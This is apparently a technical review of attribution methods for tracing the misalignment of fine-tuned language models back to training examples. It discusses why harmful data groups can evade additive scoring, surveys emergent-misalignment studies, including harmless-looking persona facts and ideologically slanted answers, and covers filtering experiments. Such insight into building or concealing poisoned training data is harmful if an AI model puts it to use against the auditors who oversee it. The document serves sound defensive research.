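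| Selection method | Average score over seven tasks | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Additive influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| Influence with pairwise term | 66.9 | 52.7 |

The pairwise method was best on five of the seven tasks. Methods based on text similarity did better on GSM8K, and one of them also came first on a set of common-sense questions. The pairwise term added only about 50 seconds of computation per task. Choosing the examples with the highest additive scores did worse than random selection on average, probably because those examples resemble one another. For the same reason, an auditor who deletes the top-scoring examples may remove many copies of one problem and leave other problems in the data. However, the experiment tested how well the methods select useful data, not how well they find a harmful group.

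The pairwise term can also vanish when an auditor computes one score per example. In a game of order 2, each member of a pair gets half of the pair's coefficient, so the pairwise contribution to example i's Shapley value is proportional to u_iᵀH_f u_N. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients sum to zero, so u_N is zero. The Shapley values of the interaction-aware game then equal the ordinary influence scores. To benefit from the pairwise term, the auditor has to score groups or examine the pairs.

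### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining in a different way, by treating each training step as a small game of its own. At step t, the optimiser uses a batch B of examples to update the parameters θ_t with learning rate η. The value of a subset S of the batch is the change in validation loss if only the examples in S had contributed to that update. With a harm measure f in place of the validation loss, this is

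$$U_t(S)=f\Bigl(\theta_t-\eta\sum_{i\in S}g_i\Bigr)-f(\theta_t)$$

where the gradients g_i are those at θ_t. Because one step changes the model only slightly, a Taylor expansion around θ_t is usually accurate. Keeping the first-order term makes the game additive, and keeping the second-order term as well makes it 2-additive. Example i's Shapley value for the step is then

$$\phi_i^{(t)}\approx-\eta\,\nabla f(\theta_t)^{\top}g_i+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i^{\top}H_f\sum_{j\in B}g_j$$

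The first term measures whether training on i pushes the model towards the harm. The second contains i's share of its interactions with the rest of the batch. In tests on GPT-2, the relative error in U_t was generally below 10% with the first-order term alone and below 4% with both. The first-order scores take almost no extra time to compute, while the second-order scores roughly double the training time.

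An example's total score is the sum of its scores over all the steps. Every step starts from the actual checkpoint θ_t, which the full dataset produced, even when the subset S leaves out most of the earlier examples. The total value of S is therefore not the loss change from training a model on S alone, though Wang and colleagues interpret it as the cumulative loss change if the run had used only S. Because the checkpoints are fixed, the total value is a sum of functions that each depend on a single batch, so two examples that never share a batch have an interaction of exactly zero.

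With 5,900 examples and batches of 32, any two examples have a 31/5,899 chance, or about 0.5%, of sharing a batch in one pass through the data. After three passes, more than 98% of pairs have never been in the same batch.

If the run makes one pass with one example per batch, and the scores are computed without the Taylor approximation, each example's score is the change in harm when the run trains on it. This is the example's marginal contribution in a single order, so in each of the all-needed, any-one and any-five games, one of the ten examples gets the whole unit of blame and the other nine get zero. The scores add up to the harm, but only one real member of the group can be identified from them.

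Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the same-batch interactions made little difference. They tested whether the scores could trace a passage back to the training document it was based on, among about 320,000 documents. For passages that shared only the original's topic, the original's average rank was 145.6 with first-order scores and 141.6 with second-order scores. When they deleted documents with negative scores and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps with either type of score.

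*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) does model effects across steps. It estimates how the final loss would change if one example were left out of the step that used it and every later step were run on the altered model. To first order, this multiplies the example's gradient by a factor (I − ηH) for each later step, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian for that step's batch. These factors shrink the example's effect when later examples teach the same thing. Two copies can therefore get different scores depending on when they appear, whereas influence functions always give them the same score. But the method is still a leave-one-out estimate around the full run, so if either copy is enough to cause the harm, both can score close to zero.

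### The effect of the optimiser

The In-Run formula assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where an update is a sum of one gradient per example. Language models usually train with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its gradients, so an example's effect on the update depends on the other examples in the batch. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restores additivity by treating the optimiser's stored averages as fixed, which removes part of this interaction from the game.

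Within a single Adam run, their scores correlated at 0.999 with the measured effects of one-step updates, compared with 0.84 for the SGD formula. Their formula therefore describes single steps accurately, but this comparison doesn't test interactions between steps.

Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining with each optimiser and found a correlation of 0.06 between the two sets. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimiser. That may be right, but the low correlation is weak evidence for it, because Wang and Jia found a rank correlation of about 0.04 between Shapley values from runs that differed only in random seed.

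### One-step scores and learned group scores

In *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, Chen, Yang and Wu (2026) apply the one-step idea to fine-tuning models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their method, DualSFT, scores training examples and model parameters together to choose which examples to train on and which parameters to update. After a short warm-up, it models a single gradient step on the whole candidate pool and builds a table with a row for each example and a column for each parameter. An example's score is the sum of its row, which Chen and colleagues prove is its Shapley value in the one-step game. The second-order version includes interactions between all pairs in the pool, not only those in the same batch, but adds them to the individual scores instead of keeping them separate. It also replaces the true curvature with a positive number for each parameter. Two examples whose gradients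 have the same sign on every parameter therefore always count as redundant, even if they do harm only together.

Methods that compare texts instead of gradients usually add up individual scores too. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative called AirRep. They fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and trained a text encoder to predict which subsets would help most on a given test item. AirRep scores a group by taking a weighted average of its members' scores, with more weight on strong positive or negative scores.

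Because each weight depends on every other member, AirRep has no fixed limit on interaction order. But a group's score is a weighted average of its members' scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If ten examples look harmless separately but cause harm together, AirRep will give the group a low score. Keeping high-order terms therefore helps only if the method can also represent synergy.

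### Classifying the methods

The last column of this table lists failures that follow from each method's form, before any error from noise or from approximating the Hessian.

| Method | Order | Expansion point | Groups it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius truncation at k | k | Empty set | Groups that need more than k members; overlapping examples can get the wrong sign |
| Additive fit to random subsets | 1 | Subsets of the sampled size | Groups whose effect appears only at other sizes |
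| Shapley-weighted k-additive fit | k | Subsets of all sizes | None of the blame with every coalition measured, but the scores may not show who acts together |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | Full dataset | Groups with spare members, where one deletion changes nothing |
| Influence function | 1 | Full dataset | The same groups, and others whose effect grows sharply with the size of the deletion |
| Second-order parameter change (Basu and co-authors) | 2 | Full dataset | Groups whose effect comes from a curved harm measure |
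| Interaction-aware influence | 2 | Full dataset | Groups whose harm stays level until many members are gone |
| First-order In-Run Data Shapley | 1 in each step | Each checkpoint of the actual run | Members that arrive before or after the harm appears |
| Second-order In-Run Data Shapley | 2 in each step | Each checkpoint of the actual run | The same members, unless they share a batch with those that get the blame |
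| Leave-one-out within a run | 1 | Actual run on the full dataset | Groups with spare members |
| DualSFT, second-order version | 2 | Warm-up checkpoint | Groups of examples with similar gradients that do harm only together |
| AirRep | No fixed limit | Random subsets of 1,000 examples | Groups whose members all score low separately |

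## Reading attribution results from misaligned fine-tuned models

Nearly all published attribution results on harmful fine-tuning come from order-1 methods. Researchers usually check these results by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining, which often reduces the harm. Because this check removes many examples at once, it can also reveal interactions between them, even when researchers weren't looking for any.

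### The bad-advice experiments

Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran the most detailed tests of this kind. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, for one pass over the 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and did the same with bad automotive and educational advice. They also fine-tuned ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, and all ten became misaligned.

To score the training examples, they sampled ten answers to each test question from the misaligned model. They subtracted the question's average grade from each answer's grade and used the differences to weight the answers in a gradient. This gradient contrasts misaligned with aligned answers to the same question, so what the answers have in common, such as being in English, cancels out. They compared this gradient with each training example's gradient, using both plain cosine similarity and an influence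 function that approximates the Hessian with EK-FAC to save compute. Both methods score each example individually, with no terms for pairs. As a baseline, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that estimates how unsafe a text is.

Each filter had 12 retraining runs, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three data orderings. The table compares the career-advice results with an additive game that has the same v(N), v(∅) = 0, and scores that rank the examples correctly.

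| Training set | Additive prediction | Observed misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | 45% | About 45% |
| Without a random 20% | 36% | Barely changed |
| Without the top-scored 20% | At most 36% | About 40% |
| Without the bottom-scored 20% | At least 36% | Almost 55% |
| Only a random 5% | 2.3% | Slightly above 45% |
| Only a random 1% | 0.5% | Little misalignment |

EK-FAC and cosine similarity performed about equally well. WildGuard did worse. Removing the 20% of training examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

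### Redundancy and a possible threshold

Removing the top-scored fifth of the examples lowered the misalignment rate by only 5 points, and removing a random fifth did almost nothing. In an additive game, removing a random fifth would lower the rate by 9 points on average, and removing the worst fifth would lower it by at least that much. The remaining examples evidently make up for the missing ones, so the data is redundant. The jump in misalignment between 1% and 5% of the data also suggests a threshold, as in the any-five game.

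The evidence for a threshold is weaker, because smaller datasets also mean shorter training. With batches of 16, the full dataset gives 369 updates, 5% gives 19 and 1% gives four. The learning rate rises over the first ten updates, so under the same settings a model trained on 1% never reaches the full rate. In Paulo and colleagues' runs with repeated data, the top-scored 1% (59 examples) was enough to produce most of the misalignment, but the bottom-scored 1% produced barely any.

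However, repetition itself makes the examples somewhat redundant, because they share a fixed amount of training. The result for removing 20% is more reliable, since repetition barely changed it. The fixed-size mixtures of good and bad examples in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* are better evidence for a threshold, although adding good examples can itself reduce misalignment.

The outcome scale could also make training examples look redundant when their effects are additive. Suppose each example adds some amount to a hidden tendency towards misalignment, and the observed rate rises with this tendency but levels off near 45%. Removing a random fifth of the examples would then lower the tendency without lowering the rate.

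The bottom-scored examples are harder to explain this way. Removing the bottom fifth raised the rate, so its total contribution to the hidden tendency would have to be negative. Training on that fifth alone should then leave the model no more misaligned than it was originally. But low-scored examples do misalign a model by themselves, since the least harmful selection of 5% still gave a rate of about 20%. No single additive tendency can produce both results, whatever the scale. This argument has a gap because the rate averages 44 questions, and a group of examples might worsen answers to some while improving answers to others. An auditor would therefore need to repeat the comparison for each question.

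The results from the random samples also limit how much of the harm could depend on a small, specific group of examples. The chance that a random 5% of the data contains ten particular examples is about one in ten trillion, yet these samples produced the full misalignment rate. Most of the misalignment therefore can't require any particular ten examples. A group that affected only one question could still go undetected, because each question contributes at most 2.3 points to the overall rate.

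Paulo and colleagues draw no conclusions about interactions, writing that their method "cannot inform us about possible interactions between training on specific types of examples". This is true of the scores, but the retraining results do contain some information about interactions.

### Why the rankings still work

Additive scores ranked the examples well. Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by score, divided it into ten equal bins, and trained a separate model on each. The misalignment rate generally rose with score across the whole range, though not at every step. It was about 20 points higher for the top bin than for a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower for the bottom bin. The scores therefore contain more information than a short list of the worst examples.

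A simple model shows how rankings can be right when sums are badly wrong. Suppose that training on example i alone, for long enough, would give a misalignment rate of a_i, and that v(S) is the average of a_i over the examples in S. Training on a random subset then gives the same rate, on average, as training on the full set, while removing the worst examples lowers the rate and removing the mildest raises it. If all the a_i are equal, v is the any-one game multiplied by a constant, so it has interactions of every order.

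The model fits the data only roughly. The 20% removals imply an average a_i of about 65% for the top fifth of examples and 5% for the bottom fifth. If a random tenth of the data gives about 45%, the top bin gave about 65%, which matches the removal estimate, but the bottom bin gave about 25%, which is well above it. Low-scored examples therefore do more harm on their own than their removal suggests.

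To find the Shapley values in this averaging game, add the examples in random order. If example i comes first, v rises from 0 to a_i. If it comes in position p, it moves the average of the earlier examples towards a_i by a fraction 1/p of the gap. Averaging over positions gives

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\bigl[\bar a+H_n(a_i-\bar a)\bigr],\qquad H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$$

where ā is the average over the other examples. Exact Shapley values therefore rank the examples by a_i, and so do leave-one-out effects and additive fits to random subsets. Möbius truncation at pairs gives

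$$\phi_i^{(2)}=a_i-\frac{n-1}{4}\,(a_i+\bar a)$$

With more than six examples, the scores rank the examples in exactly the reverse order of a_i, so an auditor who removed the top-scored examples would remove the mildest ones.

Even exact Shapley values are easy to misread. For 5,900 examples, H_n is about 9.26, so with an average of 45%, every example with a_i below about 40% has a negative Shapley value. Such an example lowers the average when it is added to worse ones, but a model trained on it alone could still give misaligned answers more than a third of the time.

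The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different seeds of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own. The scores may partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task, since training on the lowest-scored fifth of examples also reduced bad advice within the training domain, from about 95% of answers to just under 80%.

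### Detecting bad examples and attributing joint effects

Many studies mix bad examples with benign ones so that they have labels to check the attribution scores against. *Concept Influence* uses four datasets, each half benign and half bad: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to maths problems. Its method replaces the gradient of the model's output with the gradient of an internal activation that represents a concept, such as "evil". A language model then grades each retrained model from 0 to 100 on how strongly it shows the trait.

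In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model much more "evil" than training on the full mix. With insecure code, the score was near 1 for the full mix and about ten times as high for the selected subset. The rest of the data must therefore have suppressed the behaviour. An additive game can represent this with negative values for the benign examples, but the averaging model explains it equally well, so we can't tell from this result whether the examples interact.

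In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) test whether attribution can recover the labels themselves. They fine-tuned three models on 4,750 ordinary instructions and 250 harmful examples, after which the models gave harmful responses to at least 99% of held-out harmful requests. Their method, representation gradient tracing, describes each example by two vectors from one layer of the model: the internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient at the first word or word fragment of the response. A training example scores highly if its vectors resemble those of the harmful response under investigation.

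Of the 250 top-scored examples, between 96.6% and 99.2% were harmful, depending on the model. Influence functions reached 10% to 23%, and random selection would give 5%. This result is impressive for detection but is weak evidence about joint responsibility. In each of the four ten-example games, a method that ranked all ten examples above the harmless ones would get a perfect score, even though the number of deletions needed to end the harm ranges from one to ten across the games.

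Even the few harmful examples that the method misses could matter. At 96.6% precision, deleting the 250 top-ranked examples leaves eight or nine of the 250 harmful ones in the dataset. The deletion would prevent the harm if causing it took 50 harmful examples together, but not if any one of them were enough. Li and colleagues evaluate the ranking against the labels, so their main experiments don't distinguish these cases. A low detection score also doesn't prove that influence functions estimate leave-one-out effects badly. If the harmful examples are redundant, their true leave-one-out effects are near zero, so accurate estimates wouldn't necessarily rank them first.

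*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* similarly separates retrieval benchmarks, which test whether known supporting examples rank first, from estimates of what removal would do. The same caution applies to *Follow the Gradient*, in which Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of insecure and secure code with those of harmful answers from models trained on the insecure code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model and 60.4% with a Qwen model. This connects the insecure code with the harmful answers, but does not show how many of the insecure examples are needed to produce them.

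In the first of two retraining experiments, Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal amounts. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. When they removed the 20% of examples that each method ranked highest and retrained, the models filtered with EK-FAC were slightly less misaligned, even though WildGuard had removed more bad examples.

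The second experiment is from Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations, removed half the dataset using several methods, and retrained.

| Method for choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples left | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
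| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activations | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a linear classifier of activations) | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0.0% |

Here the judge, which was best at detecting bad examples, was also best at removing the misalignment. This is probably because the auditor could remove as many examples as there were bad ones, so a good detector removed almost all of the bad ones and their interactions no longer mattered. In the advice mixture, the auditor could remove only two-fifths of the bad examples, so it had to choose the right ones. An auditor also has to choose among bad examples in a dataset like the original career advice, where detection can't help because every example is bad.

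The table also shows that the number of bad examples left does not determine the harm. EK-FAC left fewer bad examples than the activation method but resulted in twice as much misalignment. Either the remaining bad examples differed in how strongly they caused misalignment, or the two methods left different benign examples to counteract them. Rosser and Lee give one rate per method, so some of the difference may also be random variation between training runs.

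The zero in the last row also needs care because it comes from 800 answers to eight standard questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on a mixture in which 10% to 30% of the examples were harmful recipes for one type of dish. Generic questions produced no misaligned answers at any of these fractions, but questions with a related theme did. A group of examples can therefore look harmless in a retraining test if the questions don't cover the context in which it causes misalignment.

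### Filtering production post-training data

Researchers deliberately added the bad examples to the datasets above. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a harmful behaviour that appeared by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an open model. After training on human-style preferences, the model complied with certain harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. This training used 378,000 pairs of responses, each with one marked as accepted and the other as rejected.

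Goodfire, an interpretability company, used the model's internal activations to rank the pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses matched the change in the model's behaviour. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%. Goodfire's method did better than a gradient-based method or a language-model judge, although both did better than it when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. Ranking pairs individually was evidently enough to find much of the cause.

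Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the same 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%. If the game were additive and a swapped pair had exactly the opposite effect, swapping would have twice the effect of removal and would eliminate the behaviour. The smaller-than-predicted reduction may reflect diminishing effects, but a swapped pair may not have exactly the opposite effect, and the model already gave some harmful responses before this stage.

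Goodfire also grouped the data by which of 20 language models had generated it. Removing the output of the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%. This is weaker evidence for group attribution than it appears, because it probably required removing far more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, four would account for about 76,000 pairs.

Reddy and colleagues filtered an even larger dataset, Tulu 3, which has 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe responses, then tested the retrained models with an attack that appends an optimised string of text to harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an OLMo model. Filtering with a language-model judge instead gave rates of 47.3%, 39% and 46%, respectively. The gradients contain information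 that the judge's ratings of the text do not, which matters most for datasets with no visibly bad examples.

*Concept Influence* found that a small part of a fine-tuning dataset can teach the useful behaviour as well as the whole. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the safest 5% of the data, chosen by comparing activations with an "evil" direction, gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. An auditor can therefore discard much of a dataset like this without losing the instruction-following it was meant to teach.

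Rosser and Lee's main experiment gave the least encouraging results. They fine-tuned an intermediate version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples from its real post-training data and studied seven behaviours, including presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviours, removing the top-scored 10% or 25% of examples did little or no better than removing the same number at random. Removing the top-scored 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained similar wording.

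Training on coding problems alone also brought out these behaviours, though some of them less strongly. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned them, and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. This is the any-one game on a large scale. If most of the data is enough to trigger a behaviour, no small set of examples is responsible for it, and even exact Shapley values would give each of thousands of examples only a little credit. The effect could also come from many weak contributions that add up, because removing 10% of an additive game's players at random would barely change the result either. The coding experiment better supports redundancy, since one narrow slice of the data reproduced most of the behaviours.

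Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Removing the top-scored examples reduced refusals. Training on coding problems alone did not produce refusals, but adding the top-scored quarter of the data restored them. The examples therefore increased refusals in both the full dataset and a much smaller one, as they would in an additive game. By contrast, the bottom-scored career advice lowered misalignment in the full dataset but raised it when used alone.

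Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, also study refusal, and report that training examples routinely cause "cross-feature interference". They mean that one example changes several of the model's internal features at once, not that examples interact with each other. They score each of 200 examples by taking a single gradient step from the same starting model, so the scores don't measure the joint effect of any two examples. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

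### Agreement between attribution methods

An auditor without the resources to retrain might compare several methods and trust the examples that they all rank highly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tests how far such methods agree by comparing 12 that use four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, and shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets and scored 1,000 training documents for each combination.

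Methods that used the same kind of information tended to represent the documents in similar ways, but their full rankings agreed only moderately. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little, and the rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The pattern held across models, so it probably reflects what the methods measure.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. The test fits a separate regression for each query and allows its weight to be negative, so it counts a reversed ranking as agreement. An auditor who relied on such agreement would remove documents from the wrong end of the list. Counting reversals as agreement may also help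 explain why plain gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other well in this test despite a negligible average rank correlation. The two worked about equally well as filters in the bad-advice experiments, which suggests that such reversals are not a general problem.

All 12 methods score documents one at a time, so even if they agreed, they could all miss a group of documents that does harm only in combination. Disagreement isn't reliable evidence of interactions either, because two methods that measure different kinds of similarity can give different results even on a perfectly additive dataset.

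## Judging datasets whose examples look harmless one at a time

A careful reader could flag most of the examples in the bad-advice datasets. An auditor has less evidence when every example looks harmless but the fine-tuned model is harmful. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) built such a dataset in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 short answers about personal attributes, such as taste in music. The answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, but each was harmless and none uniquely identified him. The fine-tuned model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

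Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*) also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts of this kind. When asked about its identity, the model answered as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the data and 99% after five.

The result comes from training on all 90 facts at once, so it can't show whether each fact has some effect of its own. It therefore doesn't establish that low-order attributions would miss the harm, even though each fact looks harmless by itself.

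### Harmless content and individual effects

An example that looks harmless to a reader can still have an individual effect in training. That effect is zero only if v({i}) equals v(∅). If 90 innocent-looking facts each push the model slightly towards harm, an additive method can find them all, given a suitable scale. A dataset whose facts have no effect until dozens are present could produce the same final model, but its low-order Möbius coefficients are all zero.

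Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, give clear evidence that text can look harmless and still do harm. They made a teacher model misaligned, had it answer benign prompts, and used a second model to check each answer separately and discard any that looked misaligned. They then fine-tuned a fresh Llama model on the remaining answers. Its misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 57.6%, averaged over four teachers. When the teachers answered maths problems instead, the rate reached only 25.6%, even though there were about six times as many examples. Neither result shows how the effect divides among the answers.

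An auditor might try scoring such data with a cheaper model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* suggests this is riskiest when auditors also can't predict the side effect by reading the data. The 2026 paper reports fine-tuning five further models on datasets with known side effects, and 72% of the datasets had their effect in all five. The figure was 84% for datasets whose side effects multiple-choice auditors predicted correctly, but 53% for those that none of the auditors got right.

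### Why facts might add up

Betley and colleagues suggest a Bayesian explanation for this kind of generalisation: the training answers are more probable if the speaker has a particular persona than if the speaker is an ordinary assistant. Let h be the harmful persona, a the ordinary assistant, and x_i the answer in example i. If the answers are independent once the speaker is known, training on S gives

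$$\log\frac{P(h\mid S)}{P(a\mid S)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(a)}+\sum_{i\in S}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid h)}{P(x_i\mid a)}$$

Each fact contributes its own term, so the game is 1-additive in log-odds, however harmless the facts look.

This holds for two candidate speakers but can fail with more. Suppose the harmful persona and two rivals are equally likely at first. One fact is ten times as probable under the harmful persona or the first rival as under the second rival. Another is ten times as probable under the harmful persona or the second rival as under the first rival. The odds of the harmful persona start at 1 to 2, rise to 10 to 11 with either fact alone, and reach 5 to 1 with both. In log-odds, each fact adds 0.60 alone and the two together add 2.30, so the pair has a Möbius coefficient of 1.11. Facts that together narrow down a person's identity can therefore be synergistic even on the log-odds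 scale.

### Ninety facts under two explanations

Suppose that in one dataset of 90 facts, the log-odds of a harmful answer start at −5 and rise by 1/9 with each fact, ending at 5. In a second dataset, any 40 of the 90 facts are enough to make every answer harmful, and fewer have no effect. A third dataset is also additive in log-odds but steeper, starting at −8 and rising by 0.2 with each fact.

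| Facts used for training | Each adds 1/9 to log-odds | Each adds 0.2 to log-odds | Any 40 suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 40 | 36.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 90 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

Training on 10 or 90 facts barely separates the explanations. Training on 40 separates them better, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance to try 40 and would have to test several sizes between 10 and 90.

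Averaging over random seeds can again hide a threshold, even from an auditor who has the full curve. If the threshold varies across seeds with a logistic distribution centred on 40 facts and a scale of 5, the average harm matches the steeper additive curve exactly. But the two explanations predict different behaviour in individual models. With 40 facts, every model gives harmful answers half the time under the additive explanation, while under the threshold explanation half the models always do and the other half never do.

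Testing one fact at a time is difficult because the effects can be small. In the first dataset, a single fact raises the rate by only 0.08 percentage points. To make the standard error half that size, an auditor would need about 92,000 answers from each of the two models, before allowing for differences between training runs. A null result from a few hundred answers is almost no evidence about whether the fact has such a small effect. Measuring the log-probability of a fixed harmful answer would be more sensitive, because the log-probability should rise by about 0.11 and measuring it doesn't require sampling answers.

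Each fact's exact Shapley value for the harm rate is about 1.1 points in both the first dataset and the threshold dataset. Truncating the Möbius expansion at pairs gives 0.48 points in the first dataset and zero in the threshold dataset. Switching to log-odds would correct the first dataset's score, but no change of scale helps with the threshold dataset.

### Experiments with facts in the prompt

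Berczi and colleagues did vary the number of facts, but they put the facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The rate at which Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler followed a sigmoid curve, rising most steeply around six facts and nearing 100% by 15. At 32 facts, the model's alignment score on unrelated questions fell to between 20 and 30 out of 100.

The researchers describe this as a phase change, and also model it as evidence accumulating in log-odds. The second description matters more here because equal additions to log-odds produce this kind of curve, so a sharp rise isn't evidence of a threshold. The curve also can't show whether the facts contribute equally, because at each count the model was given the same facts for every question.

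Prompting a model with examples may not show how fine-tuning on them would change its behavior. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on archaic bird names made a model behave as if it were the 19th century, but Berczi and colleagues saw essentially no such shift with up to 90 examples in the prompt. They also regard the personas that prompting produces as largely role-play.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether facts about a person have to fit together to affect what a model treats as true, which they estimated with a probe. They gave the model up to 32 facts about one of 15 historical figures or types, and in a control condition used facts shuffled in from other people. With matching facts, falsehoods the person would have believed scored higher on the probe than comparable falsehoods the person would have rejected.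 Shuffled facts did not reproduce this gap.

The control shows that not just any biographical facts produce this result. It doesn't rule out that the individual facts' effects simply add up, because facts about other people are no evidence for this person. The experiment also measures beliefs about the past, not harmful behaviour.

A stronger test would fine-tune four models: one on no facts, one on 45 matching facts, one on 45 facts about someone else, and one on all 90. If the effects are additive in log-odds, the other person's facts change the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the matching facts are present. If the other person's facts weaken the persona much more when the matching facts are present, the conflict between the two groups matters, and no additive score in log-odds can represent it.

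### The economics answers

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) studied data that a company might use. They wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose that was factually defensible and passed moderation. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each version, and a judge model scored the resulting models' answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

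Across ten areas outside economics, including criminal justice and health, the right- and left-leaning versions moved the model by about 0.2 in the expected directions. Answers to control questions about hobbies and games barely changed. On eight open questions asking what the model thought of a group or topic, the right-leaning version gave extreme answers 28% of the time (95% confidence interval 7% to 48%), versus 0% for the original model and the balanced version. The rate also depends on style, since rewriting the same right-leaning answers in an ordinary assistant's tone reduced it to 2%.

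The opposite shifts show that the content of the answers matters. By contrast, Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found that models trained to prefer coastal teams and models trained to prefer southern teams both departed from the original model's political answers, but resembled each other and had no clear partisan direction. One explanation in the paper is that training simply taught the models to express opinions. Almost any opinionated example could do that, which would make the examples redundant.

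For the economics data, many small nudges are an easy explanation. A right-leaning answer about taxation is innocuous, but it is still weak evidence about the speaker's politics. Two further tests neither confirm nor exclude this:

- Five training examples in the prompt moved the original model by about 0.15 on average with left-leaning answers, but hardly at all with right-leaning ones. This could suggest that right-leaning answers need greater numbers, but it compares prompting with fine-tuning.
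- Mixing in 200 generic assistant answers halved the left-leaning shift and nearly removed the right-leaning one. If the effects were additive and generic answers had none, nothing would have changed. Generic answers may simply push the model back towards its usual behaviour, which a model trained on them alone would reveal.

The next table lists the tests that could separate nudges from high-order interactions, and how far each study went.

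| Study | Different numbers of examples | Examples that don't fit together | One example alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berczi and colleagues | In the prompt | Contradictory answers in a fine-tuned model's prompt | In the prompt |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | In the prompt | Other people's facts, in the prompt | In the prompt |
| Graham and colleagues | Five in the prompt, 200 in fine-tuning | Generic answers mixed into fine-tuning | None reported |

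Contradictory answers in the prompt, such as reminders that an AI has no body, restored 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of fine-tuning but only 14% after five. This is consistent with log-odds building up during training, though the comparison varied the amount of training, not the number of facts. None of these studies shows that an individual fact or answer has zero effect in fine-tuning, so their results are good evidence against filtering data by reading examples individually, but weak evidence of high-order interactions.

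### Dataset structure and size

Varying the number of examples is informative only if the auditor keeps the dataset's other characteristics constant. Askin and colleagues crossed three topics with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), fine-tuned on one combination at a time, and tested the models on all of them. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. So if a subset has fewer advice questions, its effect on advice could differ for reasons unrelated to its size.

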